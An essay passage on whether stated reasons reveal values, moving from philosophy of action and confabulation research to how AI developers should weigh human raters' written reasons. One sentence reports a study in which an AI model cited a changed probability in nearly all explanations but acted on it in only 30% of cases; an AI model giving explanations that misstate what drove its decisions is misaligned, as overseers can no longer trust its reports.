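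People can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. Davidson imagines a person who poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain but also wanting him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive they acted on. Davidson argues that it is the one that caused the act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought only causation could explain how people can have many reasons for an act but perform it for only one.

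This supports a narrower claim than the sceptic needs. If the poisoner acted to get rid of Charles, the wish to spare him pain doesn't explain the poisoning, but the poisoner still had that wish. Months of devoted nursing beforehand would be good evidence of it.

A motive also does not have to be a value. Davidson's favourable attitudes include passing urges, and he mentions a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing. If the man gives in, the yen explains what he did but does not show what he values. The philosopher John Doris (2018) discusses similar cases, in which people would not offer the real causes of their behaviour to justify it. A shopper who learns that she chose the rightmost stockings because of their position is unlikely to conclude that she values things on the right.

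The sceptic could still say, correctly, that a choice is no evidence of a value that played no part in it. But explaining the choice is a separate act with its own causes. A shopper might choose stockings by their position and then mention the knit because she cares about knits. Or, as Nisbett and Wilson would suspect, she might mention it because everybody knows that stockings should have a good knit. The first premise is therefore false, but a stated reason on its own is weak evidence of a value.

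### Whether the stated reason moved the person after all

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, disputes the second premise. He distinguishes the considerations people act on from whatever makes those considerations seem convincing. His example is Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit but whose moods affect what he sees in them. Moody finds a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though in another mood he might have found it imaginative. His mood explains why the reference seemed pedestrian, but that impression is still his reason for lowering the grade.

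In the same way, position may have made the rightmost stockings look better, and the shopper may have chosen them for their apparent quality. Sandis says the shopper's stated reason would have played no part in her choice only if she would have chosen that pair whatever she thought of its quality. He believes the evidence shows that packaging and position influence choices by changing what people believe about a product.

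Sandis's account of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study is plausible but unproven, because Nisbett and Wilson didn't find out what the shoppers thought of each pair before they chose. Sandis cites a test from the 1950s in which housewives tried the same detergent in three differently coloured boxes. They thought the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and many complained that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty. The boxes evidently changed their beliefs, but the test didn't show whether those beliefs then affected what they bought.

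The order of events matters here. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who all say they chose the rightmost pair because it was the brightest:

- Sylvia believed this before she chose, and chose the pair for that reason. Her explanation is correct, although her belief about the stockings is false.
- Roberto chose by position and came up with the brightness afterwards, so he is confabulating.
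- Swati also chose by position, but she thinks the interviewer wants a justification and isn't trying to say what caused her choice.

Any of the three may or may not care about bright stockings in general. Sylvia may never think about brightness again, while Roberto may have a drawer full of bright stockings.

Another of Sandis's examples shows why acting on a reason once doesn't establish a value either. Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he thinks Arno types faster. Maureen is at least as fast, and Frank's false belief comes from a bias against women that he doesn't know he has. Sandis insists that Frank did act on his belief about typing, and that this matters morally and legally because Frank did not intend to discriminate. But it doesn't follow that Frank values fast typing. If Maureen's speed had been obvious, he might have found another reason to prefer Arno, such as a better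 telephone manner.

### Living up to a reason afterwards

A stated reason can also be a commitment. If a friend asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. The philosopher Richard Moran builds on this observation. As Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) explain in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, Moran thinks that people speak with authority about their own attitudes because it is up to them to make up their minds, not because they are expert observers of their own psychology. On this view, a rater who says that accuracy matters is taking responsibility for that position, even if accuracy did not drive their last choice.

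The philosopher David Velleman suggests why people might keep such commitments. He argues that people want their behaviour to make sense to them, so they tend to act in ways that fit how they describe themselves. Their description of themselves can then become true partly because they gave it.

Strijbos and de Bruin think that sincere commitment is often too weak. They describe a parent who concludes, after honest reflection, that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. When their spouse raises the matter, the parent reflects again and reaches the same conclusion. Eventually the spouse stops listening and wants the parent to find out what keeps them at the office and do something about it. Moran regards such self-management as treating oneself like an object. Strijbos and de Bruin reply that someone who goes jogging to clear their head, or asks a friend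 for support, is acting on good reasons. They prefer Victoria McGeer's view that people earn authority over what they say about themselves by living up to it.

Strijbos and de Bruin apply this to a shopper who chose a pair of stockings because of its position but said she chose it for its knitting pattern. In their version, the pairs differ. From then on she buys only that pattern and recommends it to friends. They say she was wrong about what caused her first choice, but has "made it true ever since" that she prefers the pattern.

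This shows that a reason can become a value, but not that the shopper already held that value on the day of the survey. Her later loyalty could therefore mislead anyone trying to learn what she cared about then. To find out whether explaining a choice creates a preference, researchers could ask a random half of shoppers for their reasons, then compare what the two halves buy a month later.

Bortolotti thinks it is too demanding to expect people's later behaviour to match what they say about themselves. If a shopper praises the texture of one pair of stockings but doesn't pick the softest pair next time, Bortolotti says, the shopper still knew what she had chosen, but her criteria for stockings hadn't settled. This is a fair defence of the shopper's self-knowledge, but a criterion that doesn't last until her next shopping trip is hardly one of her values.

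Bortolotti also argues that confabulation has benefits. People who can give reasons see themselves as competent and consistent, which helps them persist with their goals. In a study she cites, graduates looking for work tended to get more desirable job offers if they played down how much their preferences had changed. Sharing a reason also lets other people challenge it. *Confabulating Well* (Murphy-Hollies, 2024) similarly argues that confabulation is more than irrationality or self-deception.

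Most of these benefits would remain even if the reason expressed nothing the person cared about, since a flattering but false self-image can also build confidence. The exception is the chance for others to challenge the person. A manager who has told colleagues that she hires for experience may have to explain herself when she next turns down the most experienced applicant.

### Learning what to value from one's own behaviour

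Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, claims that inventing reasons after acting can give people true beliefs and useful desires. He defines *rationalisation* as working out which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them. This can be useful because instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to do sensible things without knowing why.

In Fiji, a taboo stops pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood. Most of this seafood is toxic, but women generally follow the taboo without knowing that. A mother who rationalises her own behaviour might conclude that the seafood is dangerous and keep it away from her baby too. People can also acquire aims by rationalising. A tennis player who notices that she always runs to the net after serving may decide that she is trying to win the point while her opponent is off balance, and start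 planning to do so.

Cushman compares this to a standard calculation for inferring someone's beliefs and desires from an action:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the mother starts by giving a 20% chance to the idea that a certain fish is dangerous. She expects a sensible person to avoid it 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 30% of the time if it isn't. When she notices that she avoids it, the chance that it is dangerous rises to:

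(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.43

She reasons as if the taboo were her own sensible decision. That assumption is false, but the reasoning brings her closer to the truth about the fish. It can also mislead her, because the taboo covers some harmless species.

The same calculation shows that rationalising is useless when an action is equally likely whatever the facts are. Someone who picks the rightmost of four stockings because of its position would have done so whether or not she cared about knits, so she can't learn from that choice whether she does.

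Cushman uses this point to explain a weak result. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people believed they had unconsciously chosen a holiday destination that the experimenters had actually assigned at random. Their preference for it later shifted by only 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman says people may reasonably have attributed such an odd choice to chance.

Several critics, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, think rationalisation has less influence than Cushman supposes. Tierney and Uhlmann, who worked on the police chief replication, noted that attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka argued that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate. Altay and Mercier (2020) found no sign in the data that it improves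 reasoning. They think people rationalise to protect their reputations, and that rationalising affects their behaviour because others hold them to what they have said.

Cushman replied by distinguishing "self-serving" rationalisation, which makes a person look good, from "self-benefitting" rationalisation, which improves their thinking. He accepts that the first kind exists and that its effects in standard experiments are usually small. He also says researchers have not yet established how common or powerful the second kind is, partly because psychologists tend to study choices they have designed to be random or foolish.

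If Altay and Mercier are right, the pressure to act consistently with a stated reason depends on the audience. A politician who explains a vote on television will face criticism if the next vote is inconsistent, while a rater who types a reason into a box and never hears of it again is under much less pressure.

### Moral judgments and the reasons that follow them

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral reasoning mostly comes after the judgment it defends. In his best-known example, which Bortolotti describes, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said it was wrong but struggled to say why. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, although the story had ruled these out. One participant said "there's no way I could change my mind"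 but could not explain the judgment.

Haidt uses the term *moral dumbfounding* for cases where people keep a moral verdict after giving up their arguments for it. In his view, a feeling such as disgust produces the verdict, and people then search for arguments to support it. Sandis agrees that the arguments made no difference, since people kept the verdict without them, but he denies that disgust was their "real" reason. He thinks they held the belief for no reason at all, and that disgust was only its cause.

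Others question whether the participants had run out of reasons. Bortolotti acknowledges that someone may think incest breaks a moral rule, whatever its consequences, and so have nothing further to explain. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that people tended not to believe that the siblings' behaviour was harmless. A participant who doubts the story has a good reason to mention harm, even if the interviewer keeps saying there was none.

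Bortolotti therefore puts more weight on a 2008 experiment by Simone Schnall and colleagues, in which people made harsher moral judgments when they were near something disgusting but irrelevant, such as a dirty desk. However, a 2015 review by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that the average effect of such disgust was small and disappeared after they corrected for unpublished studies.

Even if Haidt is right that judgments come before reasons, the failed arguments may express values. Suppose someone condemns Julie and Mark, saying that a child might be born with a disability, then learns that they used contraception, drops the argument and still condemns them. The argument made no difference to this verdict, but the person may care a great deal about children's health and show it by campaigning against a drug that harms unborn babies, even though that value doesn't apply to the story.

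Some of the arguments may also have been a courtesy to the interviewer. *Reason with me* (2015) points out that people who are willing to reason with others about their moral convictions show them respect and goodwill.

### Four tests

If a stated reason may or may not express a value, we need evidence from outside the sentence. Four tests can help:

- **New choices.** The person favours the quality they named when the options differ in it.
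- **Cost.** The person gives up something they want for the sake of that quality.
- **Time.** The person still cares about it weeks or months later, without a reminder of what they said.
- **Endorsement.** The person still stands by the reason after learning what caused the original choice.

The first test needs a comparison with shoppers who never mentioned the knit. If 80% of them choose the finer knit anyway, then an 80% rate among those who praised it doesn't show that their praise expressed their values. The third test also needs care, because people who see an old answer may accept it as their own, as they did in the choice-blindness experiments.

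A compulsion could pass the first three tests. A gambler who says he bets for the excitement may keep betting for years and lose his house while wishing he could stop. The fourth test, endorsement, is meant to exclude such cases, but a person can easily pass it with words alone. A rater who has just learned that length affected their choices can say "I still care about accuracy" without rating any differently. Endorsement is therefore more convincing when the person also changes their behaviour.

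Failing one test isn't always decisive either. The parent who works late fails the test of new choices every evening. But Davidson argues in a later essay that people can deliberately act against their own best judgment, so the parent may still value time with the children. If the parent asks for shorter hours at lower pay, that is good evidence that they do.

### The shopper, the evaluator and the voter

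The shopper who praised her stockings can't show that she values a good knit by choosing among identical pairs. Researchers could later offer her a finer knit on the left and a coarser, cheaper one on the right. If she regularly bought the finer pair, the knit would be influencing her choice even though that pair was more expensive and on the left. If she then learned that position had affected choices in the original survey, she might concede that she could have picked any of those four pairs but say that she still wants a good knit. She would have kept the value while giving up her reason for preferring that pair. Nisbett and Wilson didn't follow up with their shoppers, so nobody knows how many would have chosen and answered this way.

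The evaluator who cites education only for a favoured man is a harder case, because a single decision fits several explanations. The table shows whom three evaluators would hire.

| Applicants | Values education only | Wants a man only | Values education, but wants a man more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated man, experienced woman | Educated man | Educated man | Educated man |
| Educated woman, experienced man | Educated woman | Experienced man | Experienced man |
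| Educated man, experienced man | Educated man | Either | Educated man |

All three evaluators could cite education to explain the first decision. The second decision tests whether they will give up a male candidate for it, and only the first evaluator does. The third evaluator also values education, as the choice between two men shows, but not enough to hire a woman.

Suppose someone then shows the third evaluator all three decisions. If the evaluator says "I should have hired her" and hires the more educated woman next time, they have endorsed the reason and begun to act on it. If they reply that experience matters more after all, at least for that job, they have abandoned the reason as soon as it counted against their own decision.

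Suppose a voter opposes a higher petrol tax, the experimenter secretly reverses the answer, and the voter then defends the tax by saying it would reduce pollution. The voter may have cared about clean air all along, in which case the reason expresses a value they already held. People who oppose a policy can often see something in its favour, and the swap may have led this voter to mention only that side.

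The experimenter could ask about other ways to reduce pollution, some of them expensive for the voter, to see whether the concern affects new choices, and ask again a month later to see whether it lasts. The experimenter could also reveal the trick and ask whether the voter stands by the argument. If the voter says, "I do worry about pollution, but the tax is unfair to people in the countryside", the argument expressed a real value, even though the voter still opposes the tax. If the voter now says that the worries about pollution are exaggerated, the voter probably made the argument only to make sense of the answer on the page. Hall and colleagues measured how far voting intentions moved after such swaps, which can't distinguish these two cases.

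## When stated reasons can count as evidence of preferences

Developers can't follow up on every rater as a researcher might follow up on a shopper or a voter. If they use the Moon rater's "more accurate" as an answer key, they are treating it as *ground truth*, a record that needs no further checking. That requires three things to be true, and each could be false.

| Premise | What would count against it |
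|---|---|
| The rater had a stable preference | The verdict changes when the rater sees the same pair again, reworded or in a different order |
| The rater knew what it was | The rater's reasons don't predict their choices, or changing the quality they named makes no difference |
| The text reports it | The reasons change with the instructions or the audience, while the choices stay the same |

One changed verdict doesn't refute the first premise, since people with firm preferences also misread and misclick. But all three premises have to hold for the same rater. If each held for 80% of raters, independently of the others, all three would hold for only about 51%.

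A stated reason can also correctly report what caused a choice without being evidence of a preference. A rater who happens to be in the mood for detail might pick the longer answer and truthfully give that mood as the reason, but might choose differently the next day.

### Whether there was a preference to report

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt the first premise, drawing on sixty years of survey research. Some answers are *non-attitudes*, which people without an opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Other answers express *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher score.

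To find such answers in PRISM, the team looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Of 44 such cases, the team classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

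The team selected those 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. In a broader count, scores differed by that much in 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicates (20%). But the two answers were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and the answers in the other pairs may have differed in ways that justified different scores.

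In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts that the team considered equivalent, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points and 71% by 15 or less. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so raters in general may have seen a difference that the team didn't.

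Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms shifts the average harm rating by 13.2 points out of 100 and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures seem too high. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% appears to combine 17 prompts whose verdicts flipped when the team used only the more consistent half with 11 whose verdicts flipped when it used only the less consistent half. The first group alone would be about 11% of prompts. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of five raters, so some close votes would flip by chance.

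The team also defined "inconsistent" in an unusual way, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt 90 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives 30 to a question about avoiding injury and 90 to a request for instructions, although the second person may have read more carefully. The analysis shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not that the remaining raters have more genuine preferences.

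Repeating the same question is a cleaner test. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details shuffled. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

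Judgments of chatbots seem less stable, though the evidence is thinner. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had people both rate and rank four chatbots after talking to them, and the two methods gave the same favourite in 68.8% of cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a similar figure for repeated comparisons, 68.0%, but from only ten people. It dropped all the "slightly better" labels from its tests because they were less consistent.

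A 68% match rate between a rater's two choices on the same pair is hard to interpret. It could arise if every rater has a favourite in each pair and picks it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It could also arise if raters have unshakeable preferences about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Every label is evidence of the rater's preferences in the first case, but most labels are not in the second. Showing each pair four times would help distinguish the two cases, because raters would split two–two on about 15% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second.

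Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such checks into data collection by repeating some items, rewording some, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing items that involve the same value. In a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds only $250 to a bill of $5,000. But these checks can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

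### Whether the noise averages out

Noisy preferences can still be useful in large numbers. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two answers, a majority of 101 raters will choose it about 98% of the time. Real data can also be very stable in aggregate. When *LLMAdBench* (2026) randomly split people's judgments of adverts in chatbot answers into halves, the reliability of the estimated preferences was about 0.97. Reliable ratings are harder to get for individual items. For spoken answers, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that even moderate reliability took three or four raters per item.

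Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that preferring an answer in 75% of contexts is a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they object that averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. If padding gives each rater a 60% chance of choosing the worse answer, a majority of 101 raters will choose the worse answer about 98% of the time. Another 101 raters would probably make the same mistake, so the result would also be highly reliable.

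Consistent answers don't show that a rater's stated reasons drive their judgments. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's views on what a robot should do, gives more weight to participants who give the same answers when scenarios are repeated. That reduces the influence of people who answer at random, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would also get full weight.

People who choose consistently may still not know why they choose what they do. In the kidney study, the people with the most stable answers gave the patients' features importance scores that were furthest from the weights fitted to their choices. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these people relied on very few features but said that more had counted. The difference was only just significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features.

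### A reason as a noisy measurement

Instead of believing or ignoring a stated reason, a developer can treat it as a measurement that is sometimes wrong. How much it should change the developer's mind depends on how often raters give that reason when it is true and how often they give it when it isn't:

P(driver | reason) = P(reason | driver) × P(driver) / P(reason)

Suppose that either accuracy or length decided the Moon rater's choice. Before reading the note, the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it was accuracy. Raters write "more accurate" 55% of the time when accuracy decided the choice and 45% of the time when length did. These figures are invented, but they imply that 49% of all notes say "more accurate", about the same as the share of NVIDIA's justifications that contained a word for correctness. After reading the note, the developer should put the chance that accuracy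 decided the choice at:

(0.55 × 0.4) / (0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.6) = 0.45

The rater's note, "more accurate", only raises the chance from 40% to 45% that accuracy drove the judgment, because raters often write the same thing when length drove it. Ten such notes from one rater may add little more if the rater writes "more accurate" out of habit.

Now suppose that the rater wrote "the short one says they landed in 1972". Perhaps 10% of raters would write this if the error had decided their choice, but only 1% if length had. The chance that accuracy decided the choice is then:

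(0.10 × 0.4) / (0.10 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6) = 0.87

The second reason is more informative because it is ten times as likely under one explanation as under the other. A reason isn't informative just because it is rare. If 2% of raters would write "it mentions Buzz Aldrin" under either explanation, that note would leave the chance at 40%. The 1% is also a guess. If raters who choose by length often look for an error afterwards to justify their choice, the figure might be 5%, and the chance would rise only to 57%.

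A developer could estimate these rates by planting known differences between answers. One group of raters would compare two answers of equal length, one of which contains a wrong date. A second group would compare two equally accurate answers, one of which is padded. If both groups give "more accurate" as their reason about equally often, that reason is very weak evidence of what decided a choice.

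Most reasons people give are probably more like "more accurate" than like the remark about 1972. *DesignPref* (2025) found six recurring themes in the 1,378 reasons that 13 designers wrote for preferring one screen design to another. The most common theme was a clean layout and readability, which a designer could cite for almost any design they liked.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* gives some evidence that concrete statements are more informative than broad ones. The broad reasons that PRISM participants gave, such as factuality, closely matched their opinions of the chosen answer (0.55) but were hardly related to text measures meant to capture the same qualities (0.03). However, participants whose written feedback in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ratings. The researchers' software detected such requests from only 7% of participants,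 and requests for longer answers from 24%.

### Turning a reason into a test

The remark about 1972 implies that correcting the date would make the short answer more likely to win. A developer could test this by later showing a random half of the raters who gave that reason the original pair, and the other half a version with the right date. If the short answer does no better with the right date, the error probably didn't decide most of their choices.

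*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) used a similar method with people choosing between sets of changes that would reverse an automated decision. The researchers altered one feature step by step until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both, which showed how much change in that feature the participant would accept. The 41 participants chose the option that best fitted their personal feature weights 80.2% of the time, rather than one that required the least overall change.

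Neither result tests whether people's written reasons were accurate. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) ran that test on AI models. When the researchers raised a probability in the scenario, one model mentioned the increase in 92–97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A study of human raters could likewise compare how often people mention a change with how often it alters their choice.

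A reason should also help to predict choices the person hasn't made yet. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had about 900 people make 20 choices each, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, a program showed some of them three guesses about their preferences, for example that they love emotional depth. One group could keep or delete each guess, and another could change it on a five-point scale. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this feedback improved predictions of the same people's other choices.

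| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete each guess | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change each guess on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The −0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the three gains were statistically significant. Feedback helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. So people seem to know something about their preferences that a few choices don't reveal, at least when somebody suggests what to comment on.

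*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that the reports PRISM participants gave after each conversation were less useful for prediction. A model that used no personal information ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding people's ratings of their reasons from other conversations didn't detectably improve this, and adding their written feedback improved it by only 0.13 points. Using a better general model, still without personal information, improved it by 1.11 points.

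Reasons people give before choosing, such as hiring criteria set in advance, are a stricter test because nobody can adjust them to fit the choice.

A developer can also test whether a stated reason helps identify the rater's choice by showing a second person both Moon answers and the reason, but not the label, and asking which answer the rater chose. "More accurate" would be little help to someone who doesn't know the facts, while the remark about 1972 would be enough to identify the answer. This tests the third premise only in part, because a clever justification that had nothing to do with why the rater chose that answer would also pass.

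The second person should guess which answer the rater chose rather than say which is better, because reading a reason can change people's minds. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, with and without arguments written by a language model. Arguments against an answer lowered its average rating in 69% of cases in one dataset and 33% in the other, and raised it in 2% and 9%. Arguments in favour had much less effect.

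### When the reason and the choice conflict

Some conflicts between stated reasons and recorded preferences are just mistakes. If a rater writes "the first one gets the year right" but selects the second response, they probably clicked the wrong button, and the developer should ask again.

It is harder to know what to do when a rater says accuracy matters most but keeps choosing longer answers that contain errors. If the developer wants to predict the rater's future choices, past choices are the better guide. Stated reasons can help when there are few choices to learn from, as in the experiment on moral dilemmas, but they shouldn't override a long record of choices.

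Serving the rater's considered values is a different aim. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an "inversion problem", in which a choice reflects habits, impulses and mistakes as well as what the person wants. If the rater chose the longer answer because they missed an error, a chatbot trained on that choice will learn to give them something they didn't want.

When people see that their choices conflict with their principles, they sometimes side with the principles. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. For these people, the stated rule was a better guide to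 what they wanted than their first choice.

However, the procedure may have encouraged them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". People who have just endorsed a rule may also want to look consistent. The evidence would be more convincing if they still followed the rule weeks later, without reminders.

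For films, people who could keep or delete the program's guesses clearly preferred the profile of their tastes that included this feedback, even though it predicted their choices no better. The feedback may still have been a success if the aim is to describe the tastes they would like a recommendation system to serve, rather than to predict their choices. But people might also like any profile that repeats what they have just said, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that some would accept a false one.

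Stated reasons may be most useful when people change how they choose. Some people in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. An AI system should learn from their earlier choices if they were getting tired, but from their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, and that researchers need to know why people changed.

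A developer could tell the Moon rater, "You say accuracy matters most, but you often choose the longer answer even when it has a mistake in it." If the rater is dismayed and starts checking dates, the developer has grounds for giving the stated reason more weight than the old labels. If the rater replies that an interesting answer matters more than a wrong date, the old labels were the better guide to the rater's values as well as their behaviour.
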